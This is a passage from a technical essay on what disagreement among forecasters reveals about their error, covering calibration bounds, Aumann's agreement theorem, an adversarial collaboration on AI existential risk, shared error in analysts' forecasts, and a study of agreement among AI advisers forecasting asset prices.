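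The variance identity also applies to the shortfall, so a group's average squared distance from the pooled-information probability is at least the variance of its forecasts. If members disagree, at least some of their forecasts must therefore differ from that probability, even if every member used their own information correctly.

### Two calibrated forecasters who are often far apart

*Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) gives an example with three possible states of the world. One version of it can be reproduced by rolling an ordinary die out of sight, where the event to forecast is that the die shows 5 or 6. Alice learns only whether it shows 6, and Bob learns only whether it shows 5.

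| Roll | Chance | Event | Alice's forecast | Bob's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 4 in 6 | Does not happen | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 1 in 6 | Happens | 20% | 100% |
| 6 | 1 in 6 | Happens | 100% | 20% |

If Alice learns that the die doesn't show 6, five numbers remain and one of them is a 5, so she should forecast a 20% chance of a 5 or 6. If Bob learns that it doesn't show 5, he should also forecast 20%, because it could still show 6. Both are calibrated, because the event happens one time in five when either of them says 20% and every time when either says 100%. But on the third of rolls that show 5 or 6, one of them says 100% and the other says 20%.

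Each forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.133. If they pooled their information, they would know the outcome every time and score 0, so the whole 0.133 comes from not pooling it. Disagreement accounts for 0.053 of this, and the other 0.08 is the error of their mean forecast. For example, when one forecasts 20% and the other 100%, the mean is 60%, but anyone who knew both forecasts and how they were made would be certain of the event.

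In the general version, two of the states have probability δ/(1+δ) each, and the event happens in both. In the remaining state it doesn't happen. The low forecast is then δ instead of 20%, and the forecasters differ by 1−δ whenever the event happens, which has probability 2δ/(1+δ). Burdzy and Pal prove that no two calibrated forecasters can be that far apart more often. If *X* and *Y* are their forecasts and δ is between 0 and ½, then

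P(|*X* − *Y*| ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ 2δ/(1 + δ).

For δ = 0.2 the limit is one third, which the die example reaches. There is no limit when δ is ½ or more. For example, if half of all events happen, a person who always says 50% and a person who always knows the answer are both calibrated, and their forecasts always differ by 50 points.

| Gap between two calibrated forecasters | Largest share of questions with a gap at least this wide |
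|---|---|
| 50 points | 100% |
| 60 points | 57% |
| 70 points | 46% |
| 80 points | 33% |
| 90 points | 18% |
| 99 points | 2% |

The full proof is long, but Burdzy and Pal also reproduce a short argument by Jim Pitman for a slightly weaker limit, 2δ. If two forecasts are at least 80 points apart, one is 20% or lower and the other is 80% or higher, so one of them must be on the wrong side of the outcome. When a calibrated forecaster gives a probability that low or that high, this happens at most one time in five. Each forecaster can therefore be wrong in this way on at most 20% of questions, so the two can be 80 points apart on at most 40%.

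Burdzy and Pitman (2019), in *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions*, show that the bound holds for any two forecasters who are calibrated on the same set of questions. They also show that the average gap between the two forecasts is at most 2*p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the share of events that happen. That is 50 percentage points if half of the events happen, but only 18 if a tenth of them do. Two calibrated forecasters must also have the same average forecast, because both averages equal *p*. If one forecaster consistently gives higher probabilities than the other, at least one of them is miscalibrated, even if the gaps are small.

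A single 80-point gap therefore does not prove that either forecaster is miscalibrated. Only a gap between 0% and 100% would, because one person's certainty must be mistaken. Frequent large gaps do show, before any question resolves, that at least one of the two is miscalibrated, though not which one. If two calibrated people forecast ten unrelated questions, the chance that they are 80 points apart on all ten is at most 1 in 59,000. But AI questions are rarely unrelated, and large gaps on ten questions that all depend on how fast AI systems improve are much weaker evidence than large gaps on ten unrelated questions.

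The limit is also looser for the widest gap in a large group. Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, prove that among *n* calibrated forecasters, the highest and lowest forecasts can differ by *g* or more on at most a fraction *n*(1−*g*)/(2−*g*) of questions, for any *g* above one half. For an 80-point gap this fraction is *n*/6, so the limit is half of all questions with three forecasters, and there is no limit with six or more. A wide gap between the highest and lowest forecasts in a large panel is therefore poor evidence of miscalibration. Comparing the same two forecasters across many questions is a better test.

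### Aumann's theorem

In the die example, the disagreement ends as soon as Alice and Bob hear each other's forecasts, and neither has to explain the evidence. If Alice says 20% and Bob says 100%, Alice learns that the die shows 5. If both say 20%, both learn that it shows neither 5 nor 6, and both lower their forecasts to 0%.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a general theorem about such cases. Its premises, which Aaronson (2004), in *The Communication Cost of Agreement*, explains in plain terms, are these:

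- Both people are Bayesians, meaning that they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability, and each knows this about the other.
- They have a common prior, so they would have given every event the same probability before they had any evidence.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's honest probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

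If all of this holds, their probabilities for the event must be equal, even if they have different evidence and neither knows what kind of evidence the other has.

People can reach common knowledge by taking turns announcing their probabilities. In Aaronson's example, one person says 5% and another says 10%. The first then moves to 8%, and the second may move as well. If the number of possible states is finite, they eventually agree. The number of announcements they need depends only on how closely they want to agree, though Aaronson had expected that people who know a lot might need to exchange nearly all of their knowledge. About a thousand announcements are always enough to bring them within ten percentage points of each other with 90% probability, and most questions need far fewer. Aaronson concludes that when people disagree, there must be some reason besides a lack of time to talk.

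Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proves that if two Bayesians have a common prior, neither can tell the other, at any point in a conversation, in which direction they will disagree. Suppose Alice has learned that the die doesn't show 6 and says nothing. She expects Bob's forecast to be 100% with probability one fifth and 20% otherwise, an average of 36%, which is higher than her own 20%. If she then announces, "I expect you to be higher than me," Bob can infer that the die doesn't show 6, and will say 100% if it shows 5 and 0% if it doesn't. The average is now 20%, the same as Alice's own forecast, so she no longer expects Bob to be higher. Hanson's proof works for any evidence, even if both people receive new private information while they talk.

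### Objections to the premises

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors "problematic" and mentions scepticism about whether the theorem bears on practical disagreements. The rules of probability determine how evidence should change a belief, but not what the belief should be before any evidence. Suppose two people start at 0.1% and 20%, and both then see the same evidence, which is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Correct updating takes them to 0.3% and 43%, which more than doubles the gap between them in percentage points.

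Different priors can explain almost any disagreement, which makes them a weak explanation without further support. Aaronson points out that people who differed only in their starting assumptions would often grant that the other side's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but outside mathematics they seldom do. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are disagreements honest?*, think typical disagreements come from random influences on belief and from each person's prior belief that they reason better than others. People seem to reject such priors when they criticize someone else, and Cowen and Hanson conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest. Their argument is about consistency and doesn't show that everyone must start from the same prior.

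Common knowledge is also hard to achieve. The paper on the unilateralist's curse notes that whatever makes data hard to share can also make it hard to establish everyone's honest estimates as common knowledge. Hanson doubts that many of the convergence theorems matter in practice. Some of the procedures require an enormous amount of information in a single announcement, others require an enormous number of announcements, and new private evidence can stop any of them from converging. *Agreeing to disagree politically* observes that Aaronson's limit also assumes no outside evidence arrives during the conversation. Hanson's result about the direction of disagreement avoids these difficulties, but it still needs the common prior.

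Real people aren't perfect Bayesians either, and they know this about each other. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers two people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the necessary calculations. If they agree that their estimates meet certain easily checked consistency conditions, they can knowingly keep disagreeing about a question only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. This error is averaged over all the ways the world might be, so it is the same whatever the facts are, and different evidence about the world can't explain a disagreement over it. Hanson infers that lasting disagreements between imperfect reasoners are not fundamentally about information, and in practice each person thinks the other's reasoning is faulty.

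### When agreement implies accuracy

Two people can agree on a forecast without having combined what they know. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin and Bob sees another, and each must forecast whether the coins show different faces (an exclusive-or, in computer science). Both say 50%, and hearing each other's forecast teaches them nothing, although together they know the answer. Their spread is zero, but the squared difference between their forecast and the pooled-information probability, which is 0 or 1, is 0.25.

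Frongillo and colleagues identify a condition, which they call rectangle substitutes, that rules out such cases. Alice's evidence is a substitute for Bob's if it lowers the expected squared error no more for someone who already knows Bob's evidence than for someone who doesn't. The condition requires this to hold however much of their evidence the two have already revealed. If the condition is met, then whenever Alice and Bob nearly agree, both are close to the forecast they would make if they pooled their information. The result holds for squared error and for a measure of distance that corresponds to the log score.

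The two coins violate the condition because seeing Alice's coin doesn't lower the expected error for someone who hasn't seen Bob's, but lowers it by 0.25 for someone who has. The die violates it too, since Alice's information lowers the expected error by 0.089 on its own and by 0.133 when added to Bob's. But in the die example, exchanging forecasts happens to reveal everything, which shows that the condition is not necessary for accurate agreement, though it is sufficient. At the opposite extreme, two people who have read the same report and nothing else gain nothing by sharing it.

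The substitutes condition also helps with combining forecasts. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) shows that without some condition on the experts' information, no method of combining their forecasts has a worthwhile guarantee. Under the paper's own version of the substitutes condition, averaging two forecasts achieves at least 71% of the improvement that full information would bring over having no information, while choosing one of the two at random guarantees only 50%. Averaging has the higher guarantee because the forecasts either differ considerably, in which case averaging helps, or are already fairly accurate.

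AI forecasters share many of their sources, so their evidence probably overlaps in this way. If they agree, they may have little left to learn from one another. But Frongillo and colleagues guarantee accuracy only relative to the pooled information, which can be incomplete or misleading.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would reduce disagreement about the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It followed the XPT, where experts and superforecasters had done little to persuade each other. Some commentators had attributed this to the short time for debate and a lack of experts who could make the case for AI risk well.

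The researchers recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of this second group were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew about AI. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

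The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, debated online and held one-on-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The researchers judged that the groups could do this well.

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
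| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The forecasts converged only slightly, and little of that was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

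If one person says 0.12% and another says 20%, their average distance from any single probability is at least 9.9 points. A typical pair therefore misses the probability that the two groups' combined knowledge would support by at least that much on average. The gap alone does not show that anyone is miscalibrated. The Burdzy–Pal bound does not limit the gap, because it is far below 50 points and concerns one event.

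The direction of the disagreement is more telling. The researchers chose people for the side they were on, everyone knew who was on which side, and at the end the highest forecast among the skeptics was still below the lowest among the concerned participants. By Hanson's result, Bayesians who share a common prior and know each other to be Bayesians can't publicly foresee whose forecast will be higher. Different information alone therefore can't explain the gap. Either the participants had different priors, or some of them reasoned badly or suspected others of doing so.

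The size of the gap also suggests that different information doesn't fully explain it. A 0.12% chance is odds of about 1 to 830, and a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a Bayesian would need evidence about 210 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For information to explain the gap, one group would have to hold evidence that strong, or the two groups' separate evidence would have to combine to that strength, and it would have to remain unshared after two months of trying to explain their views to each other. Knowledge that is hard to put into words might account for some of the gap, such as a sense of how AI systems behave or experience of how often dramatic forecasts fail.

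The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best of about 250 ideas was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant by about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 points.

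The researchers illustrate a useful crux with a concerned participant at 25% who would move to 6.2% if some event happened by 2030 and to 29.7% if it didn't. Their example skeptic, at 1%, would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. Both give the event a 20% chance. The gap between them would shrink to under 3 points if the event happened and grow to over 29 if it didn't, and the weighted average is 24 points, the same as the present gap. When two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect its outcome to bring them closer in percentage points, because each person's current probability is the average of the two they might hold later. They can expect to move closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is. The 5% therefore means that different expectations about this crux explain little of the disagreement about 2100, not that the participants would ignore the evidence.

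The groups also agreed about much of the longer-term future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The groups differed mostly about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

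Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to general views about the world. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. These look like different priors, but they may also contain errors. A person can be wrong about how often long theoretical arguments succeed, and past cases provide evidence about that.

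The institute says that motivated reasoning or other influences unrelated to evidence may have played a part. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal new evidence, but social pressure could produce the same pattern. If each group trusts its own members more than its opponents, their disagreement resembles the one in Hanson's later paper, which is about whose reasoning is worse.

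The groups could also be answering different questions. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance and not from randomness. Its example is a die with one side known to have a star and three others that might have one. One person could reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident to be that a star will come up, while another might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. A low and a high estimate of AI risk may differ in the same way. In the collaboration, however, both groups had the same written question, and the gap remained when the definition changed. Skeptics gave a median of 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, and concerned participants gave 32%.

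The lack of convergence isn't peculiar to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about such projects in other fields. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated. The Forecasting Research Institute also chose its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so it may have left out people who are easily persuaded.

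Neither side has yet proved more accurate on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Most of the collaboration's own questions resolve by 2030. If one group does better on them, its general approach will gain some support, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a few years of success should increase trust in forecasts for 2100.

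## Shared error, and when a spread can estimate total error

Even forecasters who share all their evidence can miss by the same amount if they rely on the same false assumption. An estimate of the typical forecast's error therefore depends on how much of that error the whole group shares.

### Dividing the error

Write forecaster *i*'s error as

*fᵢ* − *y* = *s* + *uᵢ*.

All forecasters have the same shared error, *s*, and each also has an individual error, *uᵢ*. Each individual error averages zero over many questions and is unrelated to *s* and to the other forecasters' individual errors. Subtracting one forecast from another cancels *s* and leaves *uᵢ* − *uⱼ*, so the spread depends only on individual error.

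Call the spread *D*. To use it in an estimate, we divide the sum of squared distances from the mean by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, because forecasts lie closer to their own mean than to the point around which they scatter. Averaged over many questions, *D* then equals the average squared individual error. If *C* is the average squared shared error, a typical forecaster's expected squared error is

*V* = *C* + *D*.

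Shared error makes up a fraction ρ = *C*/*V* of the total. If the forecasts have no constant lean, ρ is also the correlation between two forecasters' errors. A lean that everyone has counts as shared error and raises ρ. Individual error makes up the remaining 1 − ρ, so *D* = *V*(1 − ρ), and therefore

*V* = *D*/(1 − ρ).

*Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) derives this relation for financial analysts who forecast company earnings. The relation holds even when some forecasters are more accurate than others.

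Suppose forecasts of a benchmark score have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so that *D* is 25 squared points. The typical error, meaning the square root of the expected squared error, depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of the mean of ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 7.1 points | 5.2 points |
| 0.8 | 11.2 points | 10.1 points |
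| 0.9 | 15.8 points | 15.1 points |
| 0.99 | 50.0 points | 49.8 points |

The last column uses the expected squared error of the mean, which is *C* + *D*/*n*. Averaging ten forecasts removes most of the error if ρ is 0 and almost none of it if ρ is 0.9. We can't determine which row applies from the forecasts alone, because the spread is the same in every row.

The same formula gives the guaranteed minimum when ρ takes its lowest possible value, −1/(*n* − 1). In a finite group, ρ can be slightly negative because the errors may offset one another. It reaches its lowest value when they cancel completely and the mean is always exactly right. *V* is then *D*(*n* − 1)/*n*, the ordinary variance. Unlike the minimum, *D*/(1 − ρ) is an average over many questions and may be far off for any one of them.

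On yes-or-no questions, ρ can be high even when the group has no shared bias, because the randomness of the outcome adds to every forecaster's expected error. Suppose the true chance is 40%, the mean of the earlier forecasts of 10%, 30% and 80%. Their expected Brier score is then 0.327 and *D* is 0.13, so ρ is 0.60.

### Where shared error comes from

Forecasters who use the same public data share its errors. If a published benchmark score is too high because the model saw some of the questions in training, everyone who bases a forecast on that score starts from too high a number.

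A shared method can have the same effect. If twenty people expect a score to keep rising by ten points a year and it rises by twenty, their forecasts will all be about ten points too low after one year and thirty after three, even if they disagree about the details.

Copying lowers the spread directly. Suppose the spread has a standard deviation of 5 points and the shared error is also typically 5 points, so ρ is 0.5. If every forecaster then moves halfway towards the mean, the standard deviation falls to 2.5 points but the mean doesn't change. The typical forecaster's error falls from 7.1 to 5.6 points, and ρ rises to 0.8. Individual forecasts are slightly more accurate on average, but the spread now understates their error by more than before.

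An unforeseen event can give forecasters a shared error even when none of them made a mistake. If a new training method or an export ban changes the pace of progress after the forecasts are made, it shifts every forecast's error by a similar amount.

Even without surprises or copying, the spread alone can't distinguish well-informed forecasters from badly informed ones. In the model of Barron and colleagues, all analysts see the same public information, and each also has some private information. The precision of a piece of information is one divided by its error variance. If the public information has precision *h*, and each analyst's private information has precision *r*, an analyst who weighs the two correctly has

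*V* = 1/(*h* + *r*), ρ = *h*/(*h* + *r*) and *D* = *r*/(*h* + *r*)².

When *h* is 1 and the private information is nine times as precise as the public information, *V* is 0.10 and *D* is 0.09. If the private information is instead one ninth as precise, *V* is 0.90 and *D* is again 0.09. The analysts agree equally closely in both cases, but the expected squared error is nine times as large in the second. They agree in the first case because each knows a great deal, and in the second because each knows little beyond what is public.

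The two cases can be told apart once enough questions have resolved. If *SE* is the average squared error of the mean forecast, then

*V* = *SE* + (1 − 1/*n*)*D*,

and ρ is 1 − *D*/*V*. Barron and colleagues recommend averaging over many forecasts, because a single squared error is a very noisy estimate. They also warn that optimism among analysts inflates the estimate of *V*, and that copying blurs the line between public and private information.

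They cite a 1998 working paper by Byard, which applied their measures to annual earnings forecasts. Private information supplied 20% of the total precision a year before the announcement and 56% just before it. If analysts are about equally well informed, these figures imply a ρ of about 0.80 a year ahead and 0.44 just before the announcement. The typical error would then be about 2.2 times the standard deviation of the forecasts at first and 1.3 times at the end.

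In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud (2018) found a much larger ratio of error to spread in forecasts for companies in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan between 1987 and 2004. The mean forecast typically missed by 3 to 10 times the standard deviation of the analysts' forecasts, which implies a ρ between about 0.90 and 0.99. The analysts were too optimistic on average, and a year ahead their forecasts were no better than assuming earnings would stay the same.

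Guedj and Bouchaud conclude that only copying can explain such close agreement, arguing that rational analysts' forecasts would differ from one another by about as much as they miss the actual result. This inference is too strong. Nobody copies in the public-and-private model, yet the ratio of error to spread can take any value, depending on how much of the analysts' information is public. Shared optimism and shared surprises would also raise the ratio. The data do show that shared error was large, whatever its cause.

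### Stale consensus

Forecasters can also converge because their information is getting old. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026) prove this for people who use the same correct model and make exact measurements at different times.

The forecasters predict a quantity that fluctuates around a known long-run average. In each period it keeps a fraction φ of its distance from that average and receives a new random shock. A forecaster whose last measurement is *a* periods old should forecast the average plus φ*ᵃ* times the distance measured then. As the measurements age, φ*ᵃ* shrinks and all the forecasts move towards the same average, so they become more alike. Meanwhile, the expected squared error of each forecast rises, because it equals *S*²(1 − φ²*ᵃ*), where *S*² is the long-run variance of the quantity.

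In the paper's numerical example, φ is 0.8, *S*² is 1, and one forecaster's information is two periods older than the other's. The values of ρ follow from the formula for *V*, where *D* is half the squared gap because there are two forecasters.

| Age of the two forecasters' information | Expected squared errors | Expected squared gap between forecasts | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 periods | 0.36 and 0.74 | 0.378 | 0.66 |
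| 4 and 6 periods | 0.83 and 0.93 | 0.099 | 0.94 |

After three more periods without news, the squared gap between the forecasters falls by almost three quarters, while the better forecaster's squared error more than doubles. Shrestha and colleagues call this a "stale consensus". They also show that the expected squared gap always equals the difference between the two expected squared errors. The gap therefore measures how much less accurate the forecaster with older information is, but not how accurate the other one is.

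The forecasts converge only if the quantity they predict returns to a known average. A random walk has no such average, so the expected gap between forecasts stays the same however old the information gets. Because the errors still grow, the spread accounts for a shrinking share of them.

AI benchmark scores mostly rise over time instead of fluctuating around a fixed level. The theorem could apply to their departures from a trend line, provided that forecasters know the trend and the departures fade. Forecasters with old information would then all predict that scores will follow the trend line. If the trend had changed since they last looked, they would agree closely and all be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that everyone knows the right model.

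Shrestha and colleagues suggest testing the idea on forecasts with known dates. Among sets of forecasts with the same spread, those based on older information should have larger errors. They also apply the idea to systems in which several AI agents retrieve information at different times. A program that checks only whether the agents agree might treat old information as reliable, so they recommend recording the date of each agent's sources.

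### Spread as a measure of economic uncertainty

Economists want to measure uncertainty before outcomes are known, and the spread of survey forecasts is easy to compute. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) compared this spread with the probability distributions that respondents to a US survey gave for inflation and for growth in gross national product. The standard deviation of the point forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty in those distributions.

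Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Simon Sheng explained in 2010 that the spread leaves out uncertainty about future shocks that will affect everyone's forecast, so it is a poor measure of total uncertainty over long horizons and in unstable times. Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021) set out the underlying model in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, dividing each error into an individual bias, an individual random error and a common component. The common component is the accumulated effect of all the shocks between the forecast and the outcome, and more shocks can occur over a longer horizon.

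For example, suppose that common shocks add 9 squared points of error each year, while individual error stays at 16. The forecasts then have a standard deviation of 4 points at every horizon. The typical error is 5 points after one year but about 10 after ten years, and ρ rises from 0.36 to 0.85. If conditions become less stable and common shocks add 36 squared points a year, the typical one-year error rises from 5 to 7.2 points, but the spread doesn't change.

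Individual error often grows with the horizon too. The quartiles of LEAP's expert forecasts for autonomous ride-hailing were 12 points apart for 2027 and 30 points apart for 2030. But individual and shared error don't necessarily grow at the same rate, so a ρ that fits one horizon may not fit another.

Lahiri and colleagues argue that a policymaker who relies on a panel should measure its uncertainty by *V*, the uncertainty of a forecaster picked at random. The past error of the mean forecast alone would leave out most of the disagreement. They also criticize a benchmark used at the US Federal Reserve that averages the forecasters' typical errors. If two forecasters have typical errors of 2 and 8 points, that benchmark gives 5 points, but the square root of their average squared error is 5.8. The appropriate measure depends on how the policymaker uses the panel, because someone who adopts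 the mean forecast faces only the mean's error.

Some measures of disagreement even fall when uncertainty rises. *Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (Gambetti, Korobilis and colleagues, 2023) builds an index of disagreement from a monthly survey of US consumers between 1978 and 2020. The index is highest when equal shares of people give optimistic and pessimistic answers about business conditions. Consumers disagreed less during recessions, when uncertainty tends to be high. The paper explains this with a model in which larger shocks to the economy raise uncertainty and lower disagreement, while noisier information raises both. The index records only the direction of answers, so it doesn't show that numerical forecasts also converge in recessions.

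*Disagreement about Inflation Expectations* (2016), a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, tested whether disagreement predicts the size of forecast errors. It compared the Bank's absolute errors in forecasting inflation with the standard deviation of year-ahead forecasts in four surveys, allowing for the size of the Bank's past errors. A coefficient of 0.33 means that when the standard deviation was one point higher, the Bank's error was 0.33 points larger on average. Standard errors are in parentheses.

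| Survey | Four quarters ahead | Five quarters ahead | Six quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus Economics | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.39 (0.23) | 0.66 (0.41) |
| The Bank's own survey | 0.15 (0.40) | 0.63 (0.39) | 1.10 (0.45) |
| Unions | −0.05 (0.13) | −0.06 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.11) |
| Consumers | −0.07 (0.06) | −0.12 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.05) |

All six coefficients in the first two rows are positive, but only one is more than twice its standard error. The union survey's coefficients are close to zero. Among consumers, wider disagreement, if anything, went with smaller errors by the Bank. The paper calls this "relatively weak evidence" that disagreement can predict the size of the errors. The test is also indirect, because it uses the Bank's errors rather than those of the people surveyed.

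Guedj and Bouchaud found a clearer link among earnings analysts. For large US companies, the correlation between the analysts' spread and the size of their error was 0.46. But some of the companies they compared had earnings that were much harder to predict than others'. Analysts may disagree more about a company with erratic earnings, and any forecast for it is likely to miss by more. The spread could then predict the size of the error without revealing anything about the analysts' skill.

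### Panels of AI advisers

In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) tested this explanation on AI forecasts of asset prices. An investment research platform had asked versions of Google's Gemini model to forecast prices from seven perspectives, such as economic cycles or accounting risk. Ramdowar averaged the seven forecasts for each asset and used their standard deviation to measure disagreement. The study covers 928 outcomes for 232 assets, mostly shares, from forecasts issued between April and July 2026 for prices about three months ahead.

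Ramdowar sorted the forecasts into four equal groups by disagreement and compared the panel's error in each group with the error from predicting no price change. Errors are average absolute errors in percentage points. The last column is each asset's earlier price volatility, scaled to the length of the forecast.

| Disagreement | Panel's error | No-change forecast's error | Earlier volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
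| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 |

The panel's error doubled between the lowest and highest quarters of disagreement, but the error of the no-change forecast, which doesn't use the advisers, rose just as much. The advisers disagreed more about volatile assets, whose prices then moved further. Without the no-change forecast for comparison, agreement would look like a good sign of reliability.

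Earlier volatility was a better guide to error than disagreement was. The quarter of forecasts with the lowest volatility had an average error of 7.97 points, compared with 10.31 for the quarter with the least disagreement. This advantage almost vanishes without the first of the four batches of forecasts. Among assets with similar volatility, Ramdowar found no clear difference in error between forecasts with more and less disagreement.

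Ramdowar points out a limit of the comparison with the no-change forecast. The panel usually predicted small movements, with a median size of about 3 percentage points, so its error usually had to be close to that of the no-change forecast. Overall, the panel missed by 15.15 points and the no-change forecast by 14.99, a difference too small to show which was better.

The figures also suggest that the seven perspectives shared most of their error, missing most of the same price movements. Scored separately, they missed by 15.68 points on average, and averaging their forecasts lowered this only to 15.15. If squared errors shrank similarly, ρ was roughly 0.9.

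Agreement about direction was no more reliable as a sign of skill. When at least six of the seven perspectives agreed on whether a price would rise, fall or stay flat, the direction of their mean forecast was right 53% of the time, compared with 44% when fewer agreed. But when the most common direction was used as the panel's prediction instead of the direction of the mean, it was right 53% of the time with high agreement and 54% with lower agreement. When fewer perspectives agreed, one large forecast could pull the mean in a direction that most of them had not predicted.

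The study covers only four overlapping periods and one family of models, and its author founded the company that develops the platform. It can't rule out a small effect of agreement on accuracy or show how other AI systems would perform. But it does show why a link between a panel's disagreement and its error should be checked against the error of a simple forecast. For questions about AI, that forecast could extend the recent trend. If its error grows with the panel's disagreement as fast as the panel's own error does, disagreement identifies hard questions rather than bad forecasts by the panel.

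### What an estimate for AI questions would need

To estimate the total error of AI forecasts from their spread, we need a value of ρ from comparable resolved questions and a reason to expect the same value on the unresolved ones.

Estimating ρ takes many outcomes. Suppose a large panel's forecasts had a standard deviation of 5 points on ten unrelated questions, and its mean typically missed by 15 points. The estimate of ρ is then 0.9, and one forecaster's typical error is about 16 points. But if the shared errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for their average square runs from about half the estimate to three times it, so one forecaster's typical error could be between about 12 and 27 points.

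We would usually learn less than this from ten AI questions. If a single jump in capability raises the scores on ten benchmarks, the forecasters' errors on all ten count as little more than one observation of their shared error. Adding forecasters can't make up for having few independent outcomes, because it makes the estimate of the spread more precise but doesn't change the shared error on each question.

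Comparable questions should have similar forecasters, horizons and information. Even for earnings analysts, ρ appears to have ranged from below one half just before an announcement to above 0.9 in another data set. Shared error can be measured on resolved benchmark questions, but most of these had short horizons. To apply their ρ to questions about 2040, we would have to assume that shared and individual error grow at the same rate, although surprises would have many more years to add to shared error.

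A ρ of 0.9 may suit questions on which forecasters nearly agree, but it can't suit the question of what share of ride-hailing will be autonomous in 2030, where the experts' spread was much wider. Their quartiles were 10% and 40%. If their answers were roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation would be about 22 percentage points, and a ρ of 0.9 would imply a typical error of 70 points. The share can't be below 0%, and most of the experts answered 40% or less, so errors that large would be typical only if autonomous vehicles were almost certain to provide nearly all trips by 2030.

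Any reason to expect ρ to hold has to come from outside the forecasts. One reason might be that the forecasters' sources and methods haven't changed and the surprises of the next few years will probably be about as large as those in the record. Expecting surprises of that size is itself a forecast about AI progress, and the whole panel could be wrong about it.

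## Comparing disagreement with the uncertainty that forecasters state

Forecasters who give a range or a whole distribution are also predicting the size of their own errors. Someone whose distribution for a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points expects a typical error of 10 points, including error from surprises that will catch everyone. If forecasters are right about this on average, their stated uncertainty gives the total error, which can't be found from the spread of their forecasts alone. The total error and the spread together give ρ, the fraction of error that forecasters share. Disagreement also guarantees a minimum error, so even before any question resolves, we can tell that forecasters who regularly expect smaller errors than that must be underestimating them.

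### How the variance of a pool divides

To draw an outcome from a linear pool, pick a forecaster at random and then draw from that person's distribution. The draws vary because each distribution has some width and because different distributions have different centres. By the law of total variance, these two contributions add up exactly. If forecaster *i*'s distribution has mean *mᵢ* and variance *vᵢ*, then

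variance of the pool = average of *vᵢ* + variance of the *mᵢ*.

The first term, *W*, is the average stated variance. The second, *D*, is the disagreement, a variance calculated by dividing by *n* rather than *n* − 1. The choice of divisor makes little difference in a large panel.

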